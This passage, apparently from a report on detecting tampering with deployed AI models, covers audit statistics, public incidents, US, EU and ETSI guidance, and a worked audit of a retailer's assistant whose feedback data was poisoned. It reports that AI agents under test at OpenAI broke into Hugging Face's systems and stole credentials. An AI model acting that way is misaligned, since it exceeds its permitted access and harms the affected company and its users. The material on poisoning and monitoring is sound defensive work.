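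Finding no tampering is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that intruders altered a model. If a search that would detect an alteration 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1%, but if the search would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. Hugging Face's second report deserves more confidence than its first because the company had by then decoded and examined much more of the record, though nobody can say exactly how much more confidence.

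Dubach recommends stating separately whether intruders had access to something, whether they changed it and whether the change reached the public. For example, the agents had permission to alter the source code, but Hugging Face found no alteration, and no altered software appears to have reached customers. The statement "No unauthorised package shipped" would be true, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the agents could never change the code.

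Hugging Face could not easily have verified every public model the way it verified its own packages. The company decides what its packages should contain, so it can keep a list of expected hashes. Thousands of other people control the models and datasets on the site and can change them at any time. Even a complete record of the changes would not prove who made them if an intruder had stolen a user's credentials.

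Users with their own reference version can check whether the model has changed. The retailer downloaded its base model in January, so it can download the same version again and compare the hashes. A company that first downloaded the model on 12 July has no earlier copy, so it would need a signature from the model's publisher, made with a key that was never on Hugging Face's systems. A hash that the site supplied after the intrusion would show only that the download had arrived intact.

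Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It tightened the rules on what could run on its servers and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

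It later corrected its account of how long the intrusion had lasted and softened its description of the five datasets, which it had first called answer keys. noze pointed out that the July report came from the victim and that no outside forensic team had confirmed it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August, but it examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not whether every file on Hugging Face was intact.

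### Which incidents become public

Published incidents are not a representative sample of all incidents. Anthropic said it shared more technical detail about its infrastructure than usual because of the scale and complexity of the faults. xAI had to explain answers that anyone on X could read. Most of the apparent changes researchers have detected at other providers still have no public explanation.

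A company can report an incident only if somebody notices it, so conspicuous changes are more likely to become public than subtle ones. Suppose 100 conspicuous changes and 100 subtle ones happen in a year, and companies report 30 of the conspicuous changes but only one of the subtle ones. The public might then conclude that subtle changes are rare.

The same selection affects which causes are reported. A provider may be quicker to describe a software bug it has fixed than an employee it failed to supervise or a substitution that saved it money. A company under pressure might also blame one unnamed employee rather than admit that its managers approved a bad instruction. These cases therefore cannot show what proportion of changes are tampering, although they do show that several kinds of change have escaped several kinds of check.

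### Who noticed first

In the cases with a known first detector, users usually noticed the change before the company's own checks detected it. Users ask about far more subjects than a test suite covers, they use the live system with its real prompt and servers, and they can recognise an absurd answer that nobody thought to test for. They reacted within hours to a chatbot that talked about South Africa for no reason, but their complaints about Claude took weeks to stand out from the background. They would be even less likely to notice a backdoor that affected only one person's order.

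The retailer could learn more from its customers by adding a button for reporting strange answers and saving the prompt, retrieved documents and model version with each report. If a cluster of reports began on one date, the auditor would know where to look in the logs. The times below are measured from the start of each change or, for Hugging Face, from when the intruders got in.

| Case | Cause given | First to notice | Time to detection |
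|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee changed the prompt without approval | Users | Unclear |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Users | Same day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Faulty update | Apparently users | Less than a day |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Approved update with unintended effects | Some testers before release; users and staff afterwards | About three days |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure faults | Users | About three weeks before Anthropic investigated the first fault |
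| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern accused of interfering with training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion by AI agents under test at OpenAI | The company's monitoring | At most two and a half days |

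## What guidance asks for and what organisations report doing

The retailer can find plenty of official advice on checking data and models, but little of it is binding on a furniture shop. None of the main documents specifies the smallest change a check must detect.

### American guidance

The NSA and its partner agencies give the most detailed advice on data. The advice is not compulsory, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency encourages organisations to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

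The agencies recommend recording every change to a dataset in a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies are less specific about timing elsewhere. They tell dataset publishers to download their sources again "periodically" and let organisations decide how often to check a model's data, though they recommend continuous monitoring for high-stakes uses such as healthcare.

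Their advice to dilute a small number of poisoned examples with clean data now looks doubtful. Souly and colleagues later showed that a backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, so the retailer should not rely on dilution to remove it.

The agencies also suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many sites. This would not help with the retailer's own conversations, because each happens only once.

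In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks and defences for NIST, which describes the work as voluntary guidance. NIST is now linking those attacks to its catalogue of security controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is an early outline covering predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when machines will fail. The outline adds data pipelines, machine-learning libraries and model settings to a system's recorded baseline, and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It also proposes controls on who can make changes, and automated responses when an integrity check fails.

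The outline is more specific about vulnerability scanning, which organisations should do at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals. Organisations choose the intervals and the thresholds for alerts. NIST planned a full draft by mid-2026, but in October the project's page, now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline. A separate volume will cover generative systems like the retailer's assistant.

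### The European standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Some of these provisions form natural pairs.

| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Publish hashes of model components released to others | Record the address and collection time of public training data |
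| Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Log changes to system prompts and other settings |
| Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Ensure that a known good state can be restored |
| Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour |

An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. The standard also recommends monitoring models for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour, but specifies no frequency, false alarm rate or detection power. A company that retrains on user feedback faces stricter requirements and has to repeat its data checks whenever it revises the model. Companies also have to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

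Even the requirements are not law by themselves. The entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation behind the document. The retailer could still make the requirements binding on its host by writing them into the contract.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act are binding, but they cover only high-risk systems. The retailer's assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, although a system for screening its job applicants probably would be.

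The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which concerns the quality of training data, requires providers to manage how they collect data and where it comes from (RGPD, *Article 10*). The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). A provider could meet these requirements without comparing two versions of a dataset.

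The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with tampering more directly. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them. Providers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning "where appropriate". The phrase "third parties" leaves unclear how far the article covers a provider's own employees, though the sentence on poisoning does not limit who the attacker might be.

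The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically. *AI contracts*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, criticises the Act for giving little indication of what would be enough. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, so more precise expectations may follow.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must also monitor their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission must now publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. This replaces its duty to impose a compulsory template. Providers of Annex III systems who wait for the guidance will have three months to adapt their plans.

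The developer of the retailer's base model may have separate duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2025 as the start date for the obligations for general-purpose models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses further requirements for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

### What organisations report

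Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of these, 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would affect them most, organisations most often named poisoning. These answers reflect the organisations' fears and don't measure how often they were attacked.

Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and those that worried them. Respondents who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently from those who did not. Two companies with the same history of attacks could therefore give different answers depending on who completed the survey.

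IO, a company that sells compliance software, got a far more alarming result from a larger survey in 2025. Of about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the United States, 26% reported a data poisoning attack in the previous year. IO has a commercial interest in this result, which is also hard to reconcile with the lack of any confirmed poisoning among the incidents described earlier. Victims may be keeping quiet, but managers may also be counting spam, corrupted files or attacks that their filters stopped.

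Self-reports are particularly weak evidence here because few companies can tell whether they have been poisoned. Suppose attackers have poisoned 50 of 1,000 companies, 5 of those 50 discover it, and 2% of the other 950 wrongly believe they are victims. The survey would record 5 correct reports and 19 mistaken ones, a rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 5%.

If the number of poisoned companies doubled to 100, the rate would rise only to 2.8%. If the number stayed at 50 but half of those companies now discovered the attack, it would rise to 4.4%. The improvement in detection would therefore raise the rate more than the doubling of attacks, and would look like a sharp increase in attacks.

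A more useful survey would ask about companies' practices, such as whether they keep a signed manifest, when they last compared it with the live data, and whether they have ever restored an earlier model. Respondents could answer from records, and an auditor could check a sample of the answers.

### A routine audit for the retailer

The following programme is an illustration. It combines the official guidance with tests described earlier, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

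At each monthly release, the retailer signs a manifest of the training data, code, settings, weights, adapter and tokenizer. It also signs the system prompt and the help pages that the assistant can fetch. It records the serving software and chip type that the host declares, the results of the regression suite, and the names of the people who proposed and approved the release. Any later change to these needs its own entry.

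| When | Check | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Hashes of the prompt and help pages in use | The approved versions |
| Every hour | Log probabilities of a one-token reply from the host | Replies collected just after the release |
| Every day | Warranty mentions in 100 answers to customers | The usual rate of 4%, using a running total |
| Every day | A sample of logged answers, scored on the retailer's own copy of the model | What that copy would be expected to write |
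| Monthly, before training | Hashes of old records; sources and content of new ones | The last signed manifest and last month's data |
| Monthly, before release | The regression suite | Last month's model and the January reference |

The retailer has to decide how many false alarms its staff can investigate. It could set the hourly log probability check to raise an average of one a year. The daily running total described earlier, with its alarm at 8, would raise about one every 200 days if the true rate stayed at 4% and the answers were independent. Two comparisons for each release, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would add 1.2 a year. Together, these three checks would raise about four false alarms a year, not counting alarms from the other checks or from real but harmless changes.

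Each release also interrupts the hourly check. New weights change the log probabilities, so the retailer has to collect a new set of replies, which takes a day if it wants 24. With twelve releases a year, this check is unavailable on twelve days, and an insider would know the dates. On those days the retailer should score more logged answers on its own copy, although that test is less sensitive to small changes.

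The security manager holds the reference versions and the signing key in an account that neither the engineers nor the host can write to. An engineer proposes a change, and the product manager approves any changes that customers will notice. The security manager confirms that the files match the proposal before signing them. Nobody can approve their own change. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, live services and monitoring software separate identities, each with only the access it needs, so the retailer's monitor can read the reference versions but cannot update them.

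A small company without three suitable people could have one person make changes and another approve them, and pay an outside firm to keep the reference. In an emergency, one person on duty should be able to restore a recently approved release alone, as long as the system immediately notifies the others. Requiring a second signature could leave a harmful assistant running all night.

### Following one alarm

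Suppose the retailer releases a retrained model on 1 September. The model passes the regression suite, which contains few questions about damaged furniture. On 7 September the running total of warranty mentions reaches 8.

Before testing anything, the security manager saves the recent prompts, answers, retrieved documents and server records, some of which the host may soon delete. If the assistant were approving improper refunds, the retailer would restore the August release at this point and investigate afterwards. Unwanted sales advice is less urgent, so the team works through the following steps:

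1. **Repeat the test.** Customers may simply be asking about warranties more often. The team takes 2,000 questions from August and puts them to the live assistant again. Warranties appeared in 4.0% of the August answers and appear in 6.5% now. The difference is well above the 1.2 points expected from chance, so the assistant has changed. If the rate had stayed near 4%, the team would have looked at what customers were asking.
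2. **Check the change log.** The only approved change since August is the new release, and its description does not mention warranties. The host has announced no update. A signed request from the marketing department would probably have explained the alarm.
3. **Compare hashes.** The prompt, help pages, tokenizer and stored weights all match the September manifest. An altered help page would have sent the team to the page's editing history. The matching files do not show what the host is running.
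4. **Test a trusted copy.** The retailer runs the same questions through its own copy of the September model and gets 6.4%. With the August weights and the same prompt and documents, it gets 4.1%. The cause therefore lies in the new weights. If the September copy had also given about 4%, the host would have been the main suspect.
5. **Inspect the data difference.** The manifest shows 8,000 new conversations and no changes to old ones. Six accounts opened in August contributed 120 conversations about damaged furniture, and gave a "thumbs up" whenever the assistant suggested a warranty. The team retrains the model without those 120 conversations and the rate falls to 4.2%. Removing 120 random conversations instead leaves it at 6.3%, so the reduction comes from these particular examples.
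6. **Restore the earlier version.** The retailer returns to the August release. The security manager checks the release number as well as the signature. The team then repeats the first test on the live assistant to confirm that the rate has returned to about 4%.

The retailer also has to clean its data, or the October retraining will bring the behaviour back. It moves the 120 conversations out of the training set and keeps them as evidence. It also has to screen the conversations from early September, because they contain the faulty model's answers, and training on them could teach the next model the same sales pitch.

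The team still does not know whether the six accounts belong to a warranty company or to shop staff who were testing the assistant and liked its suggestions. The security manager records the incident as suspected tampering and asks for the accounts' registration details.
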